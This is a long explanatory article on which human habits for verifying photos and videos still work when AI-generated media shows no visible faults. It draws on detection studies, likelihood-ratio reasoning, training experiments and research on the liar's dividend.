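# Which human verification habits still work when synthetic media looks perfect

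## What people check when they check a video, and what perfect fakes remove

Media verification means deciding whether to believe a photograph, video, sound recording or news post. Fact-checkers and newsrooms do it professionally. Other people do it more quickly, by looking for something odd in the picture, asking whether the scene is likely, looking up the account that posted it, searching for other reports, or trying to find the person who recorded it. These habits rely on different kinds of evidence, and image, voice and video generators have weakened some more than others.

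Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a genuine recording, often of a real person. An artifact is a visible or audible fault that the generator leaves in the file, such as a malformed hand or a shadow that falls the wrong way. Much popular advice on deepfakes is to look for artifacts, which becomes less useful as generators leave fewer of them. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators up to October 2026, cites an experiment in which people performed near chance at telling synthetic faces from real portraits. A perfect fake here means a file in which a viewer can find no artifacts.

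### Three questions that viewers run together

Someone who asks "is this video real?" may be asking whether AI generated the file, whether the event happened, or whether the source (the person or outlet presenting the file) is reliable. People can easily mistake the answer to one question for an answer to the others, and recent cases show how often this leads them to wrong conclusions.

A false caption on existing footage can mislead people without any synthetic media. In November 2026, people shared a video of fast-moving red lights in the sky as footage of a suspected drone incident on 13 November at RAF Lakenheath, a US air base in Suffolk. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) established that the video was older than the incident. A viewer who searched the clip for artifacts and was reassured to find none would have become more confident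 in a false claim.

The opposite error is to spot a fake and conclude that nothing happened. A Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) examined a video of a woman stumbling off a treadmill and falling out of a gym window. The recording was fake, but a woman did die that way in Indonesia in 2024. The floods and mudslides that struck Nepal on 26 August 2026, killing at least 616 people, produced both kinds of confusion within about a day. The debris reached the valley floor at about half past eight in the morning, and according to Borkotoky (2026), in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. The next day, another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) examined a clip of water destroying a village street. The clip had visible glitches and a detection tool rated it 97.2% likely to be AI-made, so it was worthless as a recording, even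 though the disaster was real.

Filmmakers can also be open about using generated footage to show real events. *ITV Exposure doc to use AI for drama recon* (Creamer, July 2026) reported that the British broadcaster ITV had used AI for the reconstructions in a documentary on the liquid bomb plot, the 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic airliners. Knowing this gives viewers no reason to doubt the plot. Generated footage is more of a concern when the audience cannot tell it from real footage. *AI-powered documentary tests cinema's boundaries in Venice* (Reuters, 2026) described a film about the founder of the fashion brand Diesel that mixes genuine interviews and archive footage with AI video so convincing that viewers will probably struggle to notice that many sequences are not real.

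Accurately labeling a video as AI-generated doesn't make its claims true. Wu and colleagues describe a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, that carried an "AI-generated" label. The collapse never happened, and the authorities detained the publisher despite the label.

Checking the source is separate from checking the event or the pictures. In *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images*, an October 2026 fact-check for the news agency AAP, Summers looked at a Facebook page called Aussie News Today. The page, run from Sri Lanka, poses as an Australian news site and illustrates real breaking news with AI images that it passes off as photographs from the scene. A reader who checked only that the event had happened would come away trusting an unreliable page.

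EU law makes some of the same distinctions. The AI Act counts AI-made or AI-altered content as a deepfake if it resembles something real, such as a person, place or event, and would falsely appear to someone to be "authentic or truthful". In its 20 July guidelines on applying the Act, the European Commission (2026) treats authenticity and truthfulness as different properties. Authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or the process that created it, while truthfulness concerns whether the facts it represents are correct. Under the guidelines, a video of a science presenter walking in front of an AI animation of glaciers shrinking to their present size is not a deepfake. A realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on public social media is one, even though the Holocaust happened.

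Since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes deepfakes for professional purposes in the EU has had to label them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty does not apply to private individuals who post their own deepfakes on social media, so a missing label is little evidence that a video is real. Content credentials, which attach a cryptographically signed history to a file, can document how the file was made, but Wu and colleagues point out that they do not verify that the event shown occurred. An image with no detectable watermark might have come from a camera or from a generator that doesn't add one, or it might be a copy that lost its watermark.

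### Evidence in the file and evidence outside it

Everyday habits for checking a video use either file evidence, which comes from the picture or sound itself, or external evidence, such as who published the file and who else reports the event.

| Habit | Where the viewer looks | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for artifacts | The file | Whether a generator made it |
| Plausibility judgment: deciding from what one already knows whether something is likely to have happened | The scene in the file, and one's own knowledge | Whether the event happened |
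| Lateral reading: leaving a page or post to see what other sites say about its source | Outside the file | Whether the source is reliable |
| Claim search: searching for other reports of what a post says happened | Outside the file | Whether the event happened |
| Tracing a clip to whoever recorded it | Outside the file | Whether it is a genuine recording, and of what |

Plausibility judgment is hard to classify because it starts from the file's content but uses nothing the viewer has looked up. Education researchers draw a similar boundary for written text. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) separate content evaluation, which weighs the logic, evidence and coherence of a text's claims, from source credibility assessment, which considers who made the document, when and for what purpose. They add that skilled readers combine the two. Lateral reading, which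 researchers developed by watching professional fact-checkers, depends least on the content, since the reader mostly sets the text aside and relies on what third parties say about the source.

Looking for artifacts doesn't work on a perfect fake, and some checks of the file that feel more rigorous also become less reliable. A careful viewer might compare the street signs, landmarks or weather in a clip with the place it is meant to show. But some image generators now search the web, so an invented incident can contain a real street sign and the correct skyline. Wu and colleagues warn readers to judge the accuracy of the background separately from the truth of the event. They make a related point about sets of pictures. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent across outputs, so several photographs that agree with one another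 are weak corroboration because the same person may have made them all.

A perfect fake does not change the record outside the file, such as whether the account existed last week or whether a local newspaper had a reporter at the scene. People can fake that record too, but they would have to do so separately, however good the video generator is.

### How much a video is worth as evidence

Videos keep some value as evidence despite fakes, and the likelihood ratio can be used to calculate how much they lose. This ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying it by the prior odds, the odds one would give the claim before seeing the evidence, gives the odds after seeing it.

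Suppose a rumour says that a politician shouted abuse at a nurse during a hospital visit. Based on what is known of the politician and of such rumours, a viewer puts the probability that it happened at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a video of the scene appears. The chance that somebody would post such a video is, say, 90% if the incident happened and 1% if it didn't, because convincing fakes are expensive and few people make them. Dividing 90% by 1% gives a likelihood ratio of 90. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of 90 to 4, or a probability of about 96%.

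If fabrication becomes easy and 30% of false rumours of this kind acquire a convincing video, the ratio falls to 90 divided by 30, which is 3. The odds become 3 to 4, and the probability that the rumour is true falls to about 43%. Out of 1,000 rumours, 200 are true, and 180 of those come with a video. Of the 800 false ones, 8 used to come with a video and now 240 do. So 180 of the 188 rumours with a video used to be true, and now 180 of 420 are. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others.

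The video still raises the probability that the rumour is true from 20% to 43%, but that is no longer enough for the viewer to believe it. The video would be worthless as evidence only at a ratio of 1, when convincing videos appear for false rumours as often as for true ones. So once fakes are perfect, a video's value as evidence depends on how often people fabricate videos of that sort. Further improvements to the generator matter only if they lead more people to use it.

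Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, sets out an argument by Don Fallis that compares deepfakes with harmless king snakes whose colouring resembles that of the venomous coral snake. The more mimics there are, the less the colouring tells a predator. Harris thinks videos lose value as evidence when fakes probably exist, even if none do in a given case, while *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, a reply to Fallis, holds that the threat may be negligible. In one of Harris's examples, fakes cast far more doubt on a video of a politician uttering a slur than on one of the same politician uttering a platitude, though both are equally easy to make. Hardly anyone would bother to forge the platitude, so that video remains good evidence.

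As the Nepal clip illustrates, the ratio for "the event happened" is different from the ratio for "this is a genuine recording". People who fabricate disaster footage often follow the news, so a real flood leads to fake flood videos as well as real ones. A clip may therefore be fairly good evidence that there was a flood somewhere, even if it is poor evidence that anyone filmed what it shows.

Evidence from outside the video enters the same calculation. In the hospital example, a viewer left 43% confident that the incident happened would get back to 96% by finding evidence 30 times likelier if it happened than if it did not, perhaps a reporter's interview with a patient in the ward. This works only if the new evidence is independent of the video, so a news site that has merely embedded the clip adds almost nothing.

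### Telling real from fake, and merely doubting more

Counting how many fakes someone catches is a misleading way to score people in experiments on these habits, because a person who calls everything fake catches them all.

Discernment is how much more often a person accepts true items than false ones. Researchers often measure it with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) lays out the method's four outcomes. Accepting a true item is a hit and rejecting it is a miss, while accepting a false item is a false alarm and rejecting it is a correct rejection. People can produce false alarms because they cannot tell true from false, in which case they also produce many misses, or because they accept nearly everything, in which case they also score many hits.

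The measure of the ability to tell items apart is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which concerns people spotting dangerous scenes in images, gives the standard formula:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

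Two hypothetical viewers each judge a batch of real and fake videos. The trusting viewer accepts 80% of the real ones and 50% of the fakes, so d′ is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. The wary viewer accepts 50% of the real ones and 20% of the fakes, so d′ is 0 − (−0.84), again 0.84. The wary viewer lets through far fewer fakes but is no better at telling real videos from fake ones. The two differ only in response bias, a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" whatever the video. One common index of this bias, β, is 1 for a neutral judge, about 0.70 for the trusting viewer and about 1.42 for the wary one.

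A "fake" verdict is weaker evidence when it comes from a wary viewer than from a trusting one. The trusting viewer calls 50% of fakes and 20% of real videos fake, so the verdict is 2.5 times as likely for a fake as for a real video. The wary viewer catches 80% of fakes but also calls 50% of real videos fake, which lowers this likelihood ratio to 1.6.

Bias can also depend on whose side a video favours. Hubeny and colleagues call this myside bias, a lower threshold for accepting whatever agrees with one's views. Someone with it may seem gullible on one topic and sceptical on another.

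People have some ability to tell true from false, at least for ordinary news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries, who rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. Participants rated the true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, and were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32. Studies that showed a picture with the headline found a stronger lean towards doubt and no detectable difference in discernment. The analysis did not measure how people judge flawless synthetic video, which need not have the sensationalism that often makes false headlines easy to spot.

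*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) applied the same measures to video, computing d′ for telling deepfakes from actual videos and a separate score for response bias. The standard formula can't give a finite d′ when someone gets everything right, because a rate of 100% has no finite place on the bell curve. The paper made the usual correction of subtracting half a hit, which turned 27 out of 27 into 98.1%.

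When a perfect fake shows something as likely as what real videos show, nothing in the file distinguishes it from a real video. A viewer who looks only at the file will therefore accept both at the same rate, so d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, is zero. Training that viewer to look harder can change how often they say "fake", but it can't improve their ability to tell which videos are fake.

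## Looking for visible and audible faults

Advice on spotting AI images is usually a short list of things that generators get wrong. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, taught a typical list with five entries. Hands may have extra, missing or merged fingers. Skin may be glossy, and the whole picture too perfect, like a magazine photograph. Objects may not work (a saucer floats beneath a cup), and lettering may be gibberish. Shadows and reflections may break the laws of physics. The scene may be culturally or historically odd, as in the AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, although spotting this is closer to judging plausibility than to checking the file. The equivalents for sound are an unnatural voice and speech out of step with the lips.

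These tips worked because older image generators reproduced the look of things but were poor at fitting the parts together, so they could put convincing skin on a hand with six fingers. Most older deepfake videos altered only the face in a real recording, so their faults were concentrated there. The mouth often moved unnaturally during speech, and Shi, Jiang and colleagues note in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) that viewers of face-swapped videos tended to look at the mouth.

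### What people could spot up to 2024

*As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 participants tried to recognise high-quality deepfakes. Average accuracy was 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video, 53.2% for images and 52.0% for text, or 55.5% overall. The uncertainty interval around each of these figures includes 50%, so the meta-analysis concluded that people detect deepfakes at chance level in every medium. The audio figure rests on only eight results, and its interval runs from 38% to 83%, so it remains unclear whether people can hear that a voice is synthetic.

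Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found almost the same average in another meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, but count it as above chance. They pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found an accuracy of 56.1%. Participants did better on real faces than on fake ones. In experiments that tried to improve detection, accuracy reached 62.2%, close to the 65.1% that Diel and colleagues found for methods such as feedback training and AI support.

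Diel and colleagues searched for papers in June and October 2024, so their averages describe how well people could detect synthetic media from generators of 2024 and earlier.

### Video from newer generators

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on newer video. They collected 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and had an AI model describe them. Seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 then made 2,420 matching fakes, some from the description alone (text-to-video) and others from the description and the real clip's first frame (image-to-video).

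Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged 30 five-second clips per session. Half the clips were fake, all were silent, and viewers could replay each up to ten times. A third came from DF26 and the rest from two slightly older collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, whose fakes mostly swap a face, re-sync the lips or animate a portrait. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes from DF26, 74.5% from CelebDF++ and 69.8% from DeepSpeak v2. In each collection, they judged about three quarters of the real clips to be real.

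Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper calls barely above chance. That is too pessimistic, because the figure should be compared with the 24.0% of real clips that viewers called fake, rather than with 50%. Viewers therefore still had some ability to tell the clips apart, with a d′ of about 0.77 for DF26 and 1.35 for CelebDF++, calculated from the pooled rates.

Viewers were practically unable to tell one generator's clips from real ones. They judged 107 clips made by LTX 2.3, an open model from Lightricks, in its image-to-video mode, and caught 27 of them (25.2%). They wrongly called nearly the same share of real clips fake (24.0%), which puts d′ at about 0.04. Automated detectors, which are programs trained to classify clips as real or fake, did better on the same clips. Three of them scored between 79.5 and 83.8 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives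 100, so the clips do contain traces of the generator that people can't see.

Among the other generators, viewers caught 47.5% of the clips from Google's Veo 3.1 and 76.5% of those from Grok Imagine 1.0, even though Grok Imagine had the highest score of the seven on a public video leaderboard. People's ratings of a generator's output are apparently a poor guide to how easily they can recognise it as synthetic.

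Two other 2026 studies tested different kinds of scene. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 1,812 real and 16,038 generated videos, and could answer "uncertain". They were right 60.3% of the time on generated clips and 71.9% on real ones. Clips from Seedance 2.0 were the hardest to recognise, at 40.7%. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI clips of historical footage, film scenes and nature. The viewers caught 79% of image-to-video clips and only 43% of text-to-video clips, the reverse of the LTX result in DF26. The study had only six clips per method and probably used a different generator for each method, so the difference may come more from the generators than from the methods.

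The likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict makes these results easier to compare.

| Clips | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 3.0 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 2.6 |
| DF26, all generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 2.2 |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 image-to-video | 25.2% | 24.0% | 1.05 |
| Crisis events, all generators | 60.3% | 22.8% | 2.6 |
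| Crisis events, Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 22.8% | 1.8 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video | 43% | 36% | 1.2 |

Even a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 is not strong evidence. Someone who thinks a clip is as likely to be fake as real, and then judges it fake by eye, should be about 69% sure it is fake at a ratio of 2.2 and 51% sure at 1.05.

### Fakes that people still catch

People did considerably better on some recent tests, and better than automated detectors. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. Volunteers filmed themselves at home doing ordinary things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers made deepfakes from the recordings. People judged 78.4% of these clips correctly, while the average detector managed 53.7%, close to chance. On DF40,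 a standard collection made from better-lit YouTube footage, people scored 74.3% and detectors 61.0%.

The detectors did poorly because Postiglione and colleagues had trained them on existing collections of mostly well-framed faces, whereas the home videos had shaky cameras, poor light and faces that were small or partly hidden. Their results are therefore little guide to the quality of the fakes. The fakes were face swaps made with five publicly available models, so the room, the body and the movements were real and only the face could reveal the manipulation. Most DF26 clips, by contrast, are entirely synthetic, so they contain no real footage for a bad face to clash with.

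Some face swaps are hard to spot, though. In the CelebDF++ part of the DF26 experiment, viewers caught 97.1% of the fakes from one older tool but only 41.7% of those from another, HifiFace, whose fakes were harder to recognise than those from most of the 2026 generators. Small faces are also harder to judge. Accuracy on DF40 rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, so people are probably less reliable when they check a clip of a distant figure on a phone.

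Pehlivanoglu, Ebner and colleagues' *Is this real?* (2026) also found that people beat machines on video but not on still images. According to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 1,900 participants correctly judged about 63% of 70 short videos of people talking, while the two algorithms performed at around chance. On 200 still faces, about 2,200 participants did no better than chance, and one of the algorithms got about 97% right.

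Results for still portraits depend heavily on how the researchers chose the pictures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 adults on real photographs and on versions of them that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 made in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 people in a test that used portraits from Midjourney v7. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept only the most realistic result. This made the test harder than one using a random sample of AI images, but people who want to deceive others presumably choose their best attempt too.

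The cues that helped in the Kim and Kim experiment were also rather vague. Among people using phones, those who said they went by skin and surface texture scored 4.0 percentage points higher than others, those who noticed a painting-like look 2.4 points higher, and those who trusted their intuition 1.9 points higher. The other common cues had no reliable link to accuracy. A painting-like look is a matter of style that a generator can lose in its next version. Age made a much bigger difference than any cue. On the same portraits, accuracy was about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*). By July 2026 the best AI model had passed both groups, at 92.8%.

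### Where viewers look

Eye-tracking helps explain why people miss visible faults. Shi and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 people watching five-second clips of physical events, such as a balloon bursting or balls rolling across a surface. Half the clips were real and half came from Veo 3.1. No people appeared in the clips, so viewers could not rely on faces. When asked to pick out the AI clips, they were right 66.4% of the time.

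When viewers were looking for signs of AI, their eyes made longer jumps across the AI clips and rested more briefly on each point than when they were following the action. Their gaze barely differed between real and generated videos, but it did differ depending on which kind they thought they had seen. Viewers who wrongly accepted an AI clip as real had looked at more points in it than those who recognized it as generated, presumably because they kept searching and found nothing. In one clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the frame while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. The viewers who were fooled had mostly looked away from the tennis ball.

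A 2026 review, *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, found no pattern of eye movements that reliably distinguished synthetic images across studies. Its most consistent finding was that detection becomes harder as visible anomalies disappear. The viewer therefore has to look at the right spot, not just scan a clip thoroughly, and in a fully generated scene the fault can be anywhere. Taking more time helps a little. In Pavão's experiment, quick answers were close to random and accuracy improved with longer viewing, but people took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and those who came back for more rounds hardly improved.

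### Training people to see artifacts

If viewers miss faults because they look in the wrong place, telling them where to look should help. Geissler and colleagues tested this with 1,200 people in the United States, of whom 1,112 remained after the researchers removed careless or unusable responses. A control group received no training. The others received one of five kinds:

- the five tips in writing
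- the same tips, each with an example image and a sentence pointing out the fault
- a game in which players had 30 seconds to click on the fault in each example
- ten practice images with immediate feedback but no tips
- a short explanation of how image generators work

Participants then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. Two weeks later, 764 participants returned and judged a different set. The researchers also repeated the whole experiment with 600 new people after registering their hypotheses.

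| Training | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | Fakes caught two weeks later | Fakes caught in the repeat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 81.1% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% | 77.7% |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation of generators | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% | 71.8% |

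In the main experiment, only the two plain versions of the tips made a statistically significant difference. The written version added 7.5 points and the version with pictures added 13. The game also worked in the repeat experiment, but its players accepted only 74.8% of real images, compared with 83.3% in the control group. Practice with feedback had no measurable effect in either experiment, perhaps because ten images are too few to learn from.

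Geissler and colleagues conclude that the tips did not make people more suspicious of real images, but acceptance of real images fell by four points in the group that saw examples, and the statistical test could not rule out a loss of up to nine. Some of the 13-point gain in identifying fakes, from 61% to 74%, therefore probably came from people saying "fake" more often. People also became better at telling real images from fake ones, with d′ rising from about 1.28 to 1.49 when calculated from the group averages, but the 13-point gain overstates that improvement.

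By the two-week follow-up, no group in the main experiment was significantly better than the control group. In the repeat experiment, people who had seen example images still caught more fakes, 77.5% against 68.9%. The benefit of a few minutes' training may therefore last two weeks, but the study did not measure it for longer.

The fakes dated from 2024 or earlier. The researchers took half of the 20 from pictures that had already gone viral, including a false image of the Pentagon in flames. Of the other ten, six came from DreamStudio, two from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and one each from Midjourney and DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 had also made four of the five training examples, so people learned the faults of one generation of software and were tested on the same generation. The experiment shows that short training can teach people to see artifacts that exist, but it did not test images from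 2026.

Such training expires partly because people forget it, which a refresher can fix, and partly because the lesson stops being true. Suppose that 60% of the hands from some generator look wrong to a trained viewer, and that 15% of hands in real photographs do too, because of an awkward angle or motion blur. A wrong-looking hand then multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by 4, and a normal-looking hand roughly halves them. If a new generator's hands look wrong only 15% of the time, like real ones, the look of a hand no longer helps to tell its fakes from real photographs. A viewer who still relies on the lesson will go on calling 15% of real photographs fake and will be reassured by 85% of the fakes.

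Geissler and colleagues point out that tips are easy to update as new faults emerge. Updating them can help as long as generators leave faults that an untrained person can learn to see. It doesn't help with clips like those from LTX 2.3, in which people had no usable cues even with ten replays. The tips would also have to keep up with several generators at once, and a viewer rarely knows which one made the picture.

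### What people rely on when nobody sets them a test

Outside the laboratory, people still mostly look for artifacts. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members post images, videos and audio and others argue about whether AI made them. Some posts are challenges by people who already know the answer. They send the answer privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours with a score for what the community thought.

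On the 285 challenge posts with both an answer and a score, the community was right 72.3% of the time. It flagged 95 of the 119 AI items but also 55 of the 166 real ones, so its "AI" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Laboratory results for strangers working alone are in the same range, even though its members were enthusiasts who could discuss each case.

Elmas then used AI models to sort 10,745 comments by the kind of reason they gave. For 821 posts, the bot had also written a short summary of the community's arguments, so Elmas could compare the reasons individuals mentioned with those in the summary.

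| Reason given | Share of comments | Share of summaries | Comments with this reason that concluded "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something visible or audible in the file | 70.5% | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| Whether the scene makes sense in context | 20.7% | 22.7% | 57.2% |
| Consistency between frames or images | 10.4% | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their failures | 8.1% | 11.4% | 37.8% |
| Expertise in the subject shown | 4.4% | 2.8% | 34.9% |
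| Provenance, such as a reverse image search | 3.9% | 20.6% | 31.7% |

Elmas concludes that the most reliable methods are also the rarest. The study supports this only indirectly, because it did not measure how often each kind of reason led to the right answer. The last column shows only which way commenters leaned. People who cited a voice or sound problem said "AI" 74.3% of the time, and people who cited anatomy 66.3%, compared with 53.1% for all comments. These figures show how strongly commenters took each fault as a sign of AI.

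The better evidence for provenance is that it appears in 3.9% of comments but 20.6% of summaries. Elmas's explanation is that one person who finds the original settles the argument for everybody. Part of the increase must be mechanical, because a summary covers a whole thread and can include a reason that came up only once. The forum also forbids people to reveal the answer to a challenge in the comments, which probably discourages some from posting a source they have found. Even so, searching for the original clearly takes more effort than saying that the hands look wrong.

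Members with specialist knowledge or a source mostly used it to defend real material. This was needed because the community's wrong accusations outnumbered its missed fakes by 2.3 to 1, and the odds that it would call a real post AI rose by roughly 16% a month over the year of the study.

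## Doubting everything by default

A viewer who knows that the newest fakes may contain no visible fault can stop looking for faults and assume that any clip may be fake. This takes no time or skill, and it prevents some deception, since someone who believes fewer videos believes fewer fake ones. But the assumption applies equally to every clip, so it changes response bias without changing d′, the viewer's ability to tell fake clips from real ones.

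### What a general warning does

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run in 2020. In the first, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Some of the 1,396 participants watched the real recording, and the others watched a version in which the researchers had replaced the actor's face with a synthetic copy. Half of the participants also saw a notice above the clip saying that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

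The notice raised agreement by 0.5 points among people who watched the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people who watched the real video. Chance could explain the difference, so the notice made people doubt both versions about equally.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the notice raised agreement that the clip was a deepfake by 0.26 points. The share who believed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points, so the notice led some voters to reject a fact about him. However, the notice appeared directly above the clip, and Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how long its effect lasted.

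In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a public awareness campaign on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group watched the same tools make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes, and a control group watched no video. All three groups then saw eight headlines with images and said whether each event had ever happened. Four of the headlines were genuine, and four were false and AI-made.

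Participants who watched the Putin video had 1.16 times the control group's odds of calling a news item false, whether the item was genuine or false. The potato video had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Participants could barely tell genuine news from false (average d′ of 0.15, where 0 is chance), and neither video made them better at it.

The increase in doubt was small. Someone who would have called four of the eight items false would now call about 4.3 false. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a bias score for each person, the groups did not differ significantly. It is clearer that the Putin video did not help. It contained no advice on telling real news from fake, and most viewers said that it scared them and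 that they no longer knew what to believe.

Teaching people what to look for can work better than a general warning. The tips that Geissler and colleagues taught mostly preserved trust in real images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a brief expert-led course made analysts more accurate on real images, whereas earlier training had often made people more sceptical of them. General wariness of fake news seems to help much less. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-generated text, participants more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious but hardly more accurate. Vigilance also wore off, and accuracy on fake items fell from 71.2% to 60.9% as people judged more of them.

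### Doubt that spreads from labelled fakes

Watching AI-generated videos can make people doubt real ones, even when the AI videos are clearly disclosed. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 100 people at the MIT Media Lab. One group first watched videos that the researchers clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. The group that had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more, was less confident in its judgments and felt less socially connected.

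Every video in the second half was genuine, so all of this extra doubt was misplaced. Because there were no fakes in that half, the study can't show whether the same people would also have caught more of them. It does suggest that an accurate label on one clip can make viewers more suspicious of the next. Shi and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that merely knowing a clip might be AI-made can make viewers search it for anomalies.

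Misplaced doubt can have serious consequences. Ternovski and colleagues describe how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

### The liar's dividend

Widespread doubt helps people who are embarrassed by genuine recordings. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can say the footage is fake, and more people will find that believable. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

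*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend as one minus the probability an audience assigns to a genuine recording being genuine. In the earlier example of the politician and the nurse, that probability was 96% when fakes were rare and 43% once they were common, so the dividend rises from 4% to 57%. The politician gets this benefit before saying anything. The denial itself should add little, because an innocent politician would deny the incident too. If innocent politicians always deny and guilty ones deny 80% of the time, a denial lowers the probability only from 43% to 37.5%. Someone who distrusts all video gives the politician a far larger dividend, however rare fakes are.

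*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake. Its five experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022, included more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, invented for the study, in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

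The dividend was clear for scandals that people read about. Across the four experiments combined, the statement about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the one blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

Denials mostly failed to help politicians against video evidence. Schiff and colleagues made four comparisons with video, and only one showed a gain for the politician, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. They suggest that this exception may reflect the elections that had just taken place or growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. They did not test audio alone. Both video experiments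 predate the wide availability of video generators, so the result may not hold now.

Some of the dividend may also have little to do with AI. In the remaining experiment, which used text, claiming misinformation earned more support than apologising, but its advantage over a plain denial was small enough to be due to chance.

A newer experiment did find a clear effect for video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, alongside an allegation that the politician was drunk (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they called it a deepfake,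 and 3.0 each when they apologised. The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

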